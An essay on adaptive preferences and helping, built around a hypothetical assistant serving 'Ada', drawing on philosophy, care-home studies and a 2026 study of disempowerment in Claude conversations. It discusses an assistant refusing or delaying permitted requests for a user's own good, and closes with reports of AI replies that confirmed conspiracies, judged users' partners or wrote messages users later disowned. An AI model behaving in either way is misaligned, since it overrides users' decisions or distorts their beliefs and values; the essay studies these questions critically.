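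Ada's choices depend only on the order of the scores within a row, so they don't show that she is better off for going from 10 in one row to 16 in another. If we halve every score in the bottom row, it becomes 1.5, 3.5, 6 and 8. Ada makes the same choices and still regrets nothing, but she finishes on 8, lower than the 10 she started with. We could not work out from anything she does which set of scores is correct.

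Von Weizsäcker says that scores given under different tastes are not comparable. His main theorem avoids this problem by using only the order of a person's preferences. But then his ranking shows only whether a person can get from one arrangement to another by steps she welcomes. Showing that the arrangement she reaches is better for her requires a further argument.

Ada's lack of regret doesn't show that a step did her good, because if her preferences are attached, then by definition she will go on approving of any step she chose. People may come to approve even of changes that others forced on them. According to von Weizsäcker, the kings of Prussia had to work hard to induce or force their subjects to eat potatoes, and afterwards the subjects preferred potatoes to other staples. He also sees an advantage in businesses that introduce products most people would have rejected beforehand but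 later approve of. If preferences are attached, that later approval is weak evidence that the product was an improvement.

Ada's choices are better evidence than her contentment, since she made each one before she was used to the result. They support each step, but they don't settle how the last arrangement compares with the first, because she prefers having no help by 10 to 4 when she starts and having all of it by 16 to 3 when she finishes.

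The earlier judgement isn't necessarily the better one. Someone who has played the piano for ten years knows more about what playing is like than she did before her first lesson. But Ada may know less about getting on with her sister than she used to, if she has stopped trying. It matters whether she learned something about the options at each step or only got more used to one of them, and the table would look the same in either case.

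Von Weizsäcker assumes, in what he calls the Improvement Axiom, that people would choose a chain of improvements over staying where they are, even if they knew their tastes would change along the way. If that is true of Ada, she would have agreed at the start to the whole series of changes, although she would have refused to make them all at once.

The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. We could relabel the four arrangements as smoking zero, five, ten and twenty cigarettes a day without changing any of the scores. A contented smoker would then have welcomed all three increases and regretted none.

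Vanberg also warns against concluding that the end of such a chain is "truly" better for the person. A policy maker who believed this could force people straight to the end, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. The assistant could take over Ada's quarrel with her sister on its first day, despite her protests, because she would come to like the arrangement. A theory meant to respect her choices would then justify overruling her. Vanberg points out that if what matters is people making their own choices, nobody needs a correct ranking of what is good for them, and it makes no difference whether their preferences are attached.

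Before Ada accepts help with her meals, a friend could ask whether she would still want it if she knew she might end up handing over her sister as well. Von Weizsäcker assumes the answer to this question. If Ada says yes, her later requests have the support of the person she was before any of the help changed her. If she says no, she has a reason of her own to stop at the letters, even if she would be happy going further.

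## Ways to discount a request without overruling the person

A request can lose weight for one purpose and keep it for another. A patient's word is excellent evidence that her knee hurts but poor evidence of which ligament she has torn, and she still decides whether anyone operates. Similarly, Ada's request that the assistant write an apology to her sister might be weak evidence that the apology will do her good and no evidence that anyone owes her the help, but still settle whether the assistant writes it. Several philosophers have worked out parts of this middle position, mostly for people who ask for too little.

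### What a preference misleads us about

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, sorts adaptive preferences by what they mislead us about. A "well-being adaptive" preference is a poor guide to the person's own interests. She would be better off if she gave it up and then got what she came to want instead. A "justice adaptive" preference is a poor guide to what people are owed. A preference can be both, either or neither, as Begon's examples show:

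| | Poor guide to what people are owed | No problem about what people are owed |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor guide to the person's good** | A kidnap victim who grows fond of her captor and no longer wants to leave | The fox, who would enjoy the grapes but has no right to them |
| **Good guide to the person's good** | A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat | Someone who wants enough food, or wants to be free |

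The widow's case matters most for Begon's argument. She may care more about her children's health than her own, or expect that well-fed children will look after her later. If her circumstances are unlikely to change, she may be choosing sensibly. But her contentment is no reason to treat sick widowers before sick widows. A government can therefore set her preference aside when deciding what widows are owed, without calling her confused. Only the claim that a preference is well-being adaptive questions the person's judgment.

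Begon's test for justice-related adaptive preferences lets us set a preference aside if the person formed it while below the threshold for some central capability. For her rejection of an opportunity to count, she must have had that opportunity, but she doesn't have to value it, which Nussbaum seems to require. If someone enters a religious order after knowing other ways of living, her view on whether people need material comforts still counts, but the view of a woman who never had the chance of any might not.

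Ada passes this test easily, since she cooked, wrote letters and dealt with her sister for years before she handed any of it over. This is awkward for her critics, most of whom think she is mistaken about what is good for her rather than about what people are owed. That claim questions her judgment, so they can't deny disrespect by saying they are only talking about justice.

Another comfortable woman might fail Begon's test. Suppose her parents' servants kept her out of the kitchen, answered her letters and planned her days, and she now says that running one's own life isn't worth much. The test gives us a reason not to rely on her opinion when we decide which opportunities everyone should have. To fail, she need only have lacked the opportunity to run her own life, and too much help can cause that as well as too little.

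Begon's threshold also rises over time. She thinks unhealthy widows in 1944 had justice adaptive preferences, but that equally unhealthy people in the sixteenth century did not if they were as healthy as anyone could then reasonably expect to be. If assistants become as common as running water, everyone might be owed help with official letters, and Ada's requests would then look modest.

### Keeping the opportunity

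Nussbaum argued that governments should secure each central capability up to a threshold and let people choose whether to exercise it. A helper could follow a similar rule by asking whether Ada could still do a task herself if she wanted to. The assistant may cook for her every night as long as she could feed herself. If her stove breaks, the assistant should tell her, even if she hasn't used it in a year.

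The rule also explains why a helper may owe one person more than another who makes the same request. Begon points out that a person who can't walk may lack the capability for mobility until someone provides a wheelchair. Help with letters similarly restores a capability to a man who can no longer hold a pen. He would fall below the threshold without it, so a helper has no reason to ask whether he has grown too used to it.

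Abilities that fade without use are a harder case. A citizen who stays home on election day can still vote next time, but someone who leaves every difficult conversation to an assistant may lose the ability to have one. Keeping the capability takes some practice, and a helper who insists on practice no longer leaves functioning to the person's choice. Begon reports that most capability theorists reject forcing people to function, either because it backfires or because it violates their autonomy, though she thinks Nussbaum may sometimes be committed to it.

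The threshold makes this less of a problem than it seems, because Ada only needs to be able to patch up a quarrel, not to be good at it. She has lost very little if she could relearn how in a month.

### Starting a conversation

Khader leaves the details of a good life to discussion with the person concerned, a method she calls deliberative perfectionism. The person also helps decide what should change and how. A suspicion that the person's preference is bad for her is a reason to discuss it with her, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to decide the outcome.

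Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two mistakes that such a conversation could correct. One is to assume that a person who made the best of a bad situation wants what she chose. The other is to treat flourishing as a single quantity. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband, on whom she depends for income and physical safety. She is giving up some of one good to keep another, though an outsider might think she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself.

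Ada could have reasons of either kind. Her sister may hang up whenever she hears Ada's voice, or Ada may be nursing a sick friend and have no patience left this week. An assistant that asks what makes this letter hard to write may find there was nothing to worry about. It also needs to listen closely to the answer, because "I don't want to", "I can't" and "not today" call for different responses. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's approach and makes a similar point about development work, where people use "adaptive preference" for several different states of mind.

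Khader also argues that people with bad adaptive preferences fail to want some goods but still pursue others. A helper can build on the ones they still pursue. Ada won't write to her sister, but suppose she still chooses her sister's birthday present herself. A helper who wanted to bring them closer could start with the card that goes with it.

Khader thinks her method avoids paternalism because the person helps to set the aims. According to the review, this reply works only if people prefer to flourish, and Khader admits that some don't. If Ada says she knows she is losing touch with her sister and doesn't mind, the conversation has changed nothing, and the method gives the assistant no further way to press her.

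A development worker eventually goes home, but Ada's assistant is always there and could keep raising the subject indefinitely. Ada therefore needs to be able to end the conversation by saying "just write it, please", or she will be giving in rather than deliberating.

### Why a flawed preference can still settle the matter

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a daughter who worries about her father's health and sometimes withholds the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern. But if he insists and she still won't pass it, she violates his autonomy, even though salt has nothing to do with his deepest values. Enoch calls this kind of autonomy sovereignty, which here means the father's right to the last word on his own dinner. He distinguishes it from non-alienation, which is living by one's own values.

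A request can go against a person's own values and still be his to make. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist whose faith commits him to refusing a blood transfusion, but who is afraid of dying and asks for one. Enoch thinks the doctors should give it to him. The case only partly supports sovereignty, because Enoch allows that something else may justify the transfusion, such as the falsehood of the doctrine or the man's very good reasons to go on living.

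Enoch's example of a composer separates the two values better. Someone notices what looks like a mistake in her score. If she is away, correcting it may respect her decision about how the piece should go. If she is there and insists that it isn't a mistake, we can argue with her. We might even change the score out of loyalty to her deeper commitments, but then we couldn't plausibly say that we were respecting her sovereignty. He concludes that what a person would agree to under better conditions can sometimes replace her actual consent when the worry is alienation, but never when the worry is sovereignty.

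If Ada hates needing the letter, her request for it is not fully her own, but the quarrel and the apology are still hers. In his article on adaptive preferences, Enoch says that an autonomy deficit is never in itself a reason to interfere. The deficit removes one of the usual reasons against interfering, but the person keeps her sovereignty.

However, Ada's right to run her own affairs doesn't give her control over other people's work. In the father's case, the salt was already on the table. If he had asked his daughter to drive to the shop for more, she could have said no without taking any decision away from him.

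### Whether refusing help is paternalism

Refusing to help someone usually isn't coercion. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1959), the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that coercion requires other people to interfere deliberately where a person could otherwise act. Someone who can't jump ten feet in the air isn't unfree, because nobody is stopping him. Similarly, if a neighbour won't write Ada's letter, she can still do everything she could have done if she had never met him.

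Berlin added that a man too poor to buy bread can properly call himself unfree only if he believes that other people's arrangements keep him poor. Whether a refusal makes Ada less free may likewise depend on why she has nowhere else to go.

Paternalism doesn't require coercion. Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the helper's motive and on his position.

Suppose Ada asks a friend to write the apology. The friend can refuse without paternalism by saying that she is busy or doesn't want to come between sisters. If she refuses because Ada needs the practice, her motive is paternalistic, but she takes little from Ada, who had no claim on her evening. Enoch still suspects that some refusals of this kind are objectionable. He describes a woman who is committed to sexual modesty but on one occasion wants to sleep with a man. The man is free to decline, but if he does so only because it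 would go against her commitments, Enoch thinks the refusal may offend against her sovereignty, presumably because the man has appointed himself to enforce those commitments.

Ada would, however, have a claim to help from a care worker whose job includes helping with letters, so refusing it for her own good would be more like hiding her pen. The care worker can still give advice, and can refuse for reasons unrelated to Ada's good, such as not wanting to help her lie to the tax office.

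A refusal is most plausibly called paternalistic when only one person could help. If Ada couldn't write and only one person in her village could, his refusal would mean that her sister never received a letter from her. Berlin thought it wrong to block "every door but one", however kind the motive and however good the prospect behind the remaining door. The villager didn't close the other doors, but he would be taking advantage of their being closed. Ada would be in the same position with a hundred helpers to choose from if they all followed the same rule.

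Ada's assistant is most like the care worker, because its job is to help her. Refusing to help with the apology for her own good would be paternalistic, though less serious than the villager's refusal, since Ada can write. Refusing to pretend to her sister that Ada wrote every word would not be paternalistic, because this refusal protects the sister.

A helper can disguise one kind of refusal as the other. One way to check is to ask whether he would write the same letter for someone he thought had already had plenty of practice. If he would, he is refusing for Ada's own good.

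### Berlin's warning about the "real" self

Berlin did not think that people should always get their way. In a 1962 television interview, he said that human beings need some things, such as security and peace, and must be given them whether they want them or not. But he added that curtailing freedom "isn't the same as freedom".

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described a danger that begins with the reasonable thought that we may sometimes coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. We then claim to know what they need better than they do. At most, this implies that they wouldn't resist if they were as wise as we are. But we may go further and say that they already want what we are forcing on them, because a "real" self inside them has chosen it, even if the person protesting knows nothing about that self. We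 can then bully or torture people on behalf of their real selves and tell ourselves that they are free. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

If Martin says that Ada would be better off writing her own letters, she can disagree and give her reasons. But saying that the real Ada wants to write them implies that any objection she makes isn't really hers.

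Begon's distinction avoids this error. To call a preference well-being adaptive is to say that something else would be better for the person, and she may reject it. Nussbaum's rule is also safe as long as it only gives people opportunities. It becomes dangerous only on the reading Terlazzo criticised, under which nobody has an opportunity until she values it.

Khader's definition comes closer to overruling the person, because it includes a prediction that she might change her mind after examining her preference under better conditions. That is a fair reason to talk to Ada, but a helper who acts as if she had already changed her mind attributes to her a view she hasn't expressed. Reflective endorsement carries the same risk. If Ada has said that she hates needing the letter, the assistant can take that into account, but if she hasn't, it is only guessing what she would say on reflection.

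Enoch's "deep commitments" sound the most like a real self, and he gives hypothetical consent some weight, but he uses sovereignty as a safeguard. He finds it "entirely ludicrous" to coerce someone and then claim that her liberty is intact because the policy fits her deeper commitments. He says a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if it suited everyone's deep commitments.

### Five limits on the helper

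Benjamin Constant, a French liberal whom Berlin admired, thought the amount of power anyone held over people mattered more than who held it. His view is useful for Ada because a wise assistant and a foolish one may both doubt her requests, and she can't always tell which she has. The arguments about her suggest five limits that would restrict both kinds of assistant.

1. The helper needs evidence other than the request. Ada's contentment with the help doesn't count, and neither does the fact that she no longer does things herself. Better evidence would be that she tried to write the letter and couldn't, or that she says she hates needing it.

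2. The helper applies the same test to the opposite preference, such as Martin's wish to do without help. It should also examine its own preferences. One who charges by the letter will find it easy to believe that Ada needs him, and one who is tired will find it easy to believe that she needs practice.

3. The helper starts with the mildest response that might work. It can mention a concern, ask a question, offer to teach or suggest waiting, and all of these leave the decision with Ada.

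4. The helper prefers responses that Ada can undo, and saves its strongest doubts for help that she can't undo. She can put down a book that the assistant chose for her, but she can't unsend an apology.

5. Ada can appeal to somebody else. If the assistant delays or refuses, a person whom she has chosen can tell it to stop. Otherwise the assistant would be the judge of its own doubts.

Mild responses also have to be made openly. *How nudging upsets autonomy* argues that a nudge can leave a person with the last word and with a life that fits her values, yet having the last word is no longer why her life fits them. If the assistant quietly moves the cello into the hall and Ada starts to play, she may be doing what she cares about without having decided to. Telling her why the cello is there at least lets her decide. Writing deliberately dull letters so that she gives up asking would be much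 worse. Berlin thought that deceiving people, even for their own benefit, treats their ends as less important than the deceiver's.

### Ada's four requests

The assistant should simply cook for Ada. She could still feed herself, she can change her mind any evening, and the only evidence that anything is wrong is that she likes being cooked for.

Official letters are similar, provided that Ada understands what she is signing. Letters to friends are a good place to offer help that teaches. Ada could write a few lines, and the assistant could suggest changes and explain them. This might take her fifteen minutes instead of one, so it serves her better only if she wants to be able to write the letters herself. The assistant can ask her once whether she does. If she only wants the letter, it should write it and not ask again next week.

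Her request that the assistant choose her pursuits affects her ability to plan her own life, so it deserves more attention. But plenty of people choose their own hobbies badly, and nobody proposes to take the choice away from them. The assistant could offer her three suggestions instead of one and ask at the end of the month which she enjoyed. If she can't say what she liked about anything she has done in the past year, that is independent evidence of a problem. The assistant should then tell her what it has noticed and ask whether she would like to pick the next thing herself.

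The apology gives the strongest grounds for doubt. Ada can't take it back, it affects her sister, and she may have said she hates asking for it. The assistant could ask what she wants to say and offer to write it with her. It could also suggest waiting until morning, when she may be less angry. That delay is mild if the sisters live in the same town but harsh if her sister is about to board a plane, so Ada should be able to refuse it. If she still wants the assistant to write the apology, it should do so.

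Ada could also set limits in advance. Suppose that in January she tells the assistant never to write to her sister for her, and in June, during a quarrel, she tells it to write. She gave both instructions herself, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what a real Ada wants, but it does have to decide which instruction to follow. Enoch briefly considers people who deliberately arrange to be less autonomous later. He thinks they are less than fully autonomous at that later time, but he finds such cases complicated and doesn't say whether the earlier or later choice should prevail.

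If the January instruction is final, Ada has no say in June about her own family. If the June instruction cancels it at once, she can't bind herself. She could avoid both problems by deciding in January how much notice she must give to lift the limit. If she chose two days, she could give notice on Monday and have the letter on Wednesday. The assistant would still refuse her on Tuesday, but it would be enforcing a delay she chose.

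### Where the limits fail

If Ada insists every time, she gets everything she asks for. If her requests lead her to lose touch with her sister, none of these limits can prevent it. Only a refusal could, and even that might not work. A critic who wants the assistant to refuse because he thinks this loss is grave enough can argue openly that it should override her for her own good, as Berlin allowed, but he can no longer say that he is only discounting her requests.

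Evidence may also come too late. An ability that fades over ten years changes little in any one month, and by the time Ada tries to write to her sister and can't, she has already lost it. The assistant could test her from time to time, but few people want that from a helper.

Mild responses also add up. If Ada makes twenty requests a day and the assistant spends a minute questioning each one, she loses about 120 hours a year. Asking only one question for each kind of request would prevent most of this, but the assistant would then miss changes that happen after it has asked.

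Appeals work badly for private or small matters. Ada may not want a friend to read what she said to her sister, and appealing over one letter would be more trouble than writing it. She could keep the matter private by appealing to a second assistant, but if it follows the same rules as the first, it will probably give the same answer.

The limits also favour giving help, because when the evidence is poor on both sides, the assistant does what Ada asks, and she usually asks for more. That default seems right for Ada, who can dismiss her assistant and knows what life was like without it. But Enoch warns that leaving people alone isn't always the safe choice, and Ada's niece, who has never written a letter without help, won't know what she could ask for instead.

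## Does being helped change what people want? Evidence from care, effort and income

Ada's help has increased from five hours a week to ten, and she is now asking for fifteen. Her critics think the help created her wish for more. Her defenders think she always disliked chores and is handing them over as she discovers that she can. Her history fits both accounts, because she would keep asking for more either way.

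Better evidence comes from studies in care homes and laboratories that compared people who got help with similar people who didn't. Household surveys allow a rougher comparison. Nobody in these studies was much like Ada, and most of the researchers recorded what people did or how they felt rather than what they wanted.

### Three effects that look alike

Suppose Ada has not written to her sister for two years, and she asks the assistant for another letter. The help may have changed her ability, her confidence or her preference. Her request would sound the same in each case, but she would differ in other ways:

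| What has changed | If she writes a letter herself | Why she asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It is worse than her old letters | She can no longer do it well |
| Confidence | It is as good as ever, which surprises her | She wrongly thinks she can't do it well |
| Preference | It is as good as ever, as she expected | She used to like writing to her sister and no longer does |

Only a changed preference directly supports the critique. If Ada has lost the ability, that is a harm, but asking for help is as sensible as it would be with a broken wrist. If she has lost confidence, she underestimates her skill, but she may want the same things as before. Even a changed preference may be a change for the better. *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities* (Teschl and Comim, 2005) concludes from research in psychology that adaptation can be good or bad.

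### Giving residents more to decide

The best-known experiment took place in a Connecticut nursing home. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They also got choices to make and a plant to look after. She told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) reports that the residents with more responsibility improved significantly more in alertness, activity and general well-being.

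*Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports that the average happiness score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the floor with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other. The scores were taken in the week before the talks and three weeks after them. They cover 45 people, and about half of those the researchers hoped to include did not respond.

A more serious weakness is that Langer and Rodin randomly assigned the treatments to whole floors, not to individual residents. They chose floors with similar residents, but Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, points out that one floor might still have had kinder staff or more sunshine. With only one floor per treatment, a popular new nurse could have produced the same result.

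Eighteen months later, nurses' ratings and measures of health were still better for the residents with more responsibility. The study became famous for the difference in deaths. According to Green (2014), a psychologist who went back to the original articles, 7 of 47 residents had died in the group with more responsibility and 13 of 44 in the other. Langer and Rodin first reported a test statistic of 3.14 for this difference, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. A published correction reduced the statistic to about 1.74, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the treatment had no effect on deaths.

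The death rates were 15% and 30%, and in such small groups that gap is compatible with a large benefit or none, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. The correction called for "a more cautious interpretation", but few people seem to have read it. According to the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, the psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction.

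Even if the benefits were real, they would not show that being looked after had changed what the residents wanted. Alertness and activity are closer to ability than to preference. A resident could become livelier after getting a plant and still want as much help with dressing as before. The home had also taken decisions away from its residents, whereas Ada gave hers up and can take them back. Most of these residents had presumably run their own homes for decades, so we can't use the experiment to draw conclusions about a society where people have had help since childhood.

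### Helping people with a puzzle

Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer tested the effects of help more directly in *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (1982). They randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups. One group received help with a simple puzzle over several sessions, another received only encouragement, and the third had no such sessions. When the residents later worked on their own, those who had been helped did worse than they had at the start, while those who had only been encouraged improved.

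This is better evidence than the plant study, because the researchers chose at random which individuals got help. It is also evidence that well-meant help can harm performance. Residents who got help had less practice, and they may have concluded that they needed help. To find out whether they had come to prefer it, the researchers would have had to let them choose between doing another puzzle and having someone do it for them.

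The helpers also stepped in without being asked. A person who gets help she didn't request may think the helper doubts her competence. Ada has no reason to think that, because she asks for a letter only so that she can read instead. A few sessions with a puzzle also can't show what years of help would do, let alone what would happen if everyone had it.

### When needing help brings company

The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed what happens in care homes without running an experiment. Lukas, whose German dissertation builds on this work, describes five studies from the 1980s, three in Pennsylvania and two in Berlin. Trained observers watched each resident for three minutes at a time, usually coding the behaviour of the resident and whoever was with her in turn every ten seconds. They recorded a resident washing herself as independent behaviour, and asking for help, accepting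 it or refusing to wash herself as dependent behaviour.

For *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (1980), Barton, Baltes and Orzech followed 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. Of what residents did, 66% was independent self-care and only 10% was dependent. Staff made no response half the time, supported dependence in 30% of observations and supported independence in 11%. When residents did something for themselves, staff were about three times as likely to respond by encouraging dependence as independence.

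Baltes thought the staff were following a script in which old people can't manage. Staff still seem to follow it. In *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) made 1,815 observations of 55 residents in the Netherlands and found that staff took over tasks regardless of what the resident could do.

Baltes called the result learned dependence. The residents had learned that needing help reliably brought someone to them, while managing alone usually did not. In the better-known learned helplessness, a person learns instead that nothing she does makes any difference.

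If that is right, a resident may let a nurse wash her because she wants company, though she might much prefer to wash herself while the nurse sat and talked. She would then be choosing the best option available, as Baber says Jayamma was, and her preference would not have changed. If Ada asks for help with letters because she has nobody else to talk to, having a friend over for lunch would help her more than a writing lesson.

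Other findings also make it hard to say that help created a wish for more help. In one Berlin study, more than 80% of dependent self-care was going along with what someone else wanted, and residents very rarely asked for help. Many kept looking after themselves with little encouragement, which suggests that they found it worthwhile. Over the six months of the largest Pennsylvania study, residents' behaviour barely changed, and those who had lived there for years were no more dependent than recent arrivals.

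That last result is weaker than it looks. Frailer residents may have died sooner, leaving a hardier group among those who had stayed longest. Even the newest arrivals had been there for two months, so the researchers could have missed an early change. They also excluded people who were bedridden, severely confused or acutely ill, who may have included some of the most dependent residents.

Observation alone can't show that staff caused the dependence, since staff may help more when residents need more. Baltes and two colleagues therefore trained a group of carers to encourage independence, and compared 14 participants with 13 in a control group. After the training, the carers supported dependence less and independence more, and the residents did significantly more for themselves. The groups were small, and the carers still supported dependence more often than they did anything else. But the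 residents evidently could do more than they had been doing, or could relearn it, and did not have a settled preference for help that kept them from doing so.

Baltes did not think all dependence was bad. An old person might sensibly hand over her paperwork to have more time for reading, much as Ada did with her official letters. The trouble in the homes was that staff encouraged dependence in every task, whether or not the resident wanted to give it up.

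### What people who receive care say they want

Interviews come closer to measuring preferences. In *Experiences of Community-Living Older Adults Receiving Integrated Care*, every participant wanted to stay independent for as long as possible, including those who already relied on others. One said that she could no longer clean out the cabinets and that this made her a bit angry with herself, so she still wanted to be able to do it. However, participants may have said what they thought they ought to want, and nobody had asked them the same questions before they needed care.

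Accepting help can also go along with autonomy. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* found that residents who felt more autonomous were more willing to rely on staff. It also describes earlier work in which people ashamed of their limitations sought less help. So someone who starts asking for more help may only have stopped being embarrassed about it.

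The critic's best evidence from care is an offhand remark in *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, where a care worker in Hunan, China, says that old people who are always left in bed become "less and less willing to move". That sounds like a changed preference, but it could also be stiffness or a fear of falling, and we can't tell which from one worker's impression.

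*The distinctiveness of human aging II* suggests that staff may create needs in residents who had none, which goes beyond Baltes's data. Staff may well do this if abilities fade without use. But someone can need help without wanting it, as the woman with the cabinets did.

All of these people live in societies that admire independence, and most learned to admire it long before they needed care. If they still want to do things for themselves, that may be because of what everyone around them believes. Studying them can't show whether the wish would persist in a society where hardly anybody did their own chores.

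### Whether people can learn to like effort

Ada is healthy, so experiments on healthy adults may apply better to her. Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld combined 170 studies in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (2024) and found that the more mental effort a task took, the worse people tended to feel while doing it. This favours Ada's defenders, because if nearly everyone finds effort unpleasant, she may have wanted to be rid of her official letters long before she had an assistant.

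Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola point out in *The Effort Paradox* (2018) that people who avoid effort also sometimes enjoy it, or value a thing more because it was hard to get. A person who likes a bookcase more because she assembled it would lose something if an assistant built it for her, even if the assistant's shelves were straighter.

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed in *Learned Industriousness* (1992) that when rewards repeatedly follow hard work, working hard comes to feel less unpleasant, and people put more effort into later tasks, even different ones. Help could therefore change preferences if it gives people the rewards without the effort. Ada used to get a good dinner only if she cooked one. Now she gets one whether or not she cooks, so she no longer learns from dinner that effort is rewarded.

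Georgia Clay and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Rewarding Cognitive Effort Increases the Intrinsic Value of Mental Labor* (2022). They paid some people according to how much effort they put into a memory task, and others regardless of effort. Everyone then chose how difficult their arithmetic problems should be, knowing they would get no more rewards. Those paid for effort tended to choose harder problems. The researchers found this with 121 people in a laboratory, and again in a series of online experiments with 1,457.

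This study comes closer than any of the care-home studies to showing that preferences changed, because people chose between easy and hard work. Confidence could still explain part of the result, since someone who has just earned money for trying hard may expect to do well at sums.

The experiment also tested the reverse of Ada's situation. Clay and colleagues showed that rewarding effort can increase people's appetite for it, but not that comfort reduces that appetite, because the two groups would differ in the same way if unearned rewards had no effect on the people who got them. They also did not test whether the preference lasts, and Ada has plenty of other ways to learn that effort is rewarded, such as playing her cello. A society where assistants did nearly everything might offer fewer of these, but no experiment lasting an hour or so could tell us how much that would matter.

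### Getting used to more

If people get used to what they have, Ada may soon take fifteen hours of help for granted and want twenty. Nobody seems to have tracked people's satisfaction as their help increased, but several surveys have tracked it as their income changed.

In ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people every year, satisfaction with money depended partly on the past. The useful comparison is between people who have the same income now but reached it in different ways:

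| Income compared with earlier | Satisfaction compared with people on a steady income |
|---|---|
| Lower than a year ago | Lower |
| Higher than a year ago | Also lower |
| Falling over a longer period | Lower |
| Rising over a longer period | About the same |

The long-term results may mean that people get used to gains in income much more than to losses. Someone whose income has risen to £30,000 feels no better off than someone who has always had that income, while someone whose income has fallen to £30,000 feels worse off. This supports Nussbaum's remark that pampered people may be unusually discontented once the pampering stops.

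The evidence for losses is stronger than the evidence for gains. People on rising and steady incomes would also be equally satisfied if they judged only their present income. Getting used to a higher income doesn't explain the short-term result either, since a recent rise went with lower satisfaction.

Following the same people through a change is a better way to test how they respond to gains. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and Macculloch used data on 7,812 people in Germany from 1984 to 2000. They found that people adapted to changes in income within four years, but found no clear evidence of adaptation to changes in status.

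People don't get used to everything. Clark, Diener and colleagues also used German data and found results consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce and widowhood, but little sign that men adapted to unemployment. Ada might likewise go on feeling the lack if her comfortable life deprived her of something as important to her as a job is to many men, so her satisfaction is modest evidence that it hasn't.

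None of this evidence measures ability or confidence, and being satisfied with an income is different from wanting a larger one. Someone can get used to a pay rise and ask for nothing more. Senik's *Is man doomed to progress?* (2006) is more relevant to wanting more. Using ten rounds of a Russian household survey, Senik found that for the same total consumption over time, people were more satisfied if it was rising. She calls this a "taste for improvement". If Ada shares it, she might enjoy getting a little more help each year, and, as her defenders say, she could have had that taste from the start rather than acquired it by being helped.

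We can't learn from these surveys what would happen if everyone's help increased together. A person whose income rises while her neighbours' stays the same may also gain status, but she can't gain status over them by getting an assistant if they all get one in the same year. Researchers could still question people before and after that year, but they would have no one without an assistant for comparison, so they would struggle to separate the assistants' effect from the effects of other changes.

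## Do people who use AI ask for help they would not endorse?

Suppose Ada's assistant is an AI system, and she gives its draft of the apology a thumbs-up before sending it. A week later she might be glad she sent it or wish she had written her own, and nobody can tell which from her request. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how often people regret this kind of help, whether it makes them worse at working alone, and whether it makes them want more of it.

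### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. A person is disempowered, in their sense, if her beliefs about reality become inaccurate, her value judgements stop being authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, or misstate her view in a public comment she asks it to write because she is short of time.

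Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to live by her values. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered. Deferring to somebody else doesn't automatically count either. By this definition, Ada's dinners don't disempower her, but the apology could if it says things she doesn't mean.

The researchers usually couldn't see what people valued or what they did after a conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first screened out conversations where disempowerment was hardly a concern, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate"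 as agreeing with "severe". The screening also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind.

The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column counts conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted against her values.

| Kind of disempowerment | Typical pattern | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
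|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The AI declares a partner "toxic" and says what the user must do | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The AI writes personal messages that the user sends word for word | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can be as high as the one before it because it includes moderate cases. For actions, "severe" means handing over many decisions in several areas of life, so Ada's apology would not qualify. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software.

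People asked Claude what to say and usually accepted its answer. Claude rarely pushed them into anything. Some sent partners, former partners or relatives the messages it wrote, then came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These people are the closest match to Ada in this research, and they asked for help that they later disowned.

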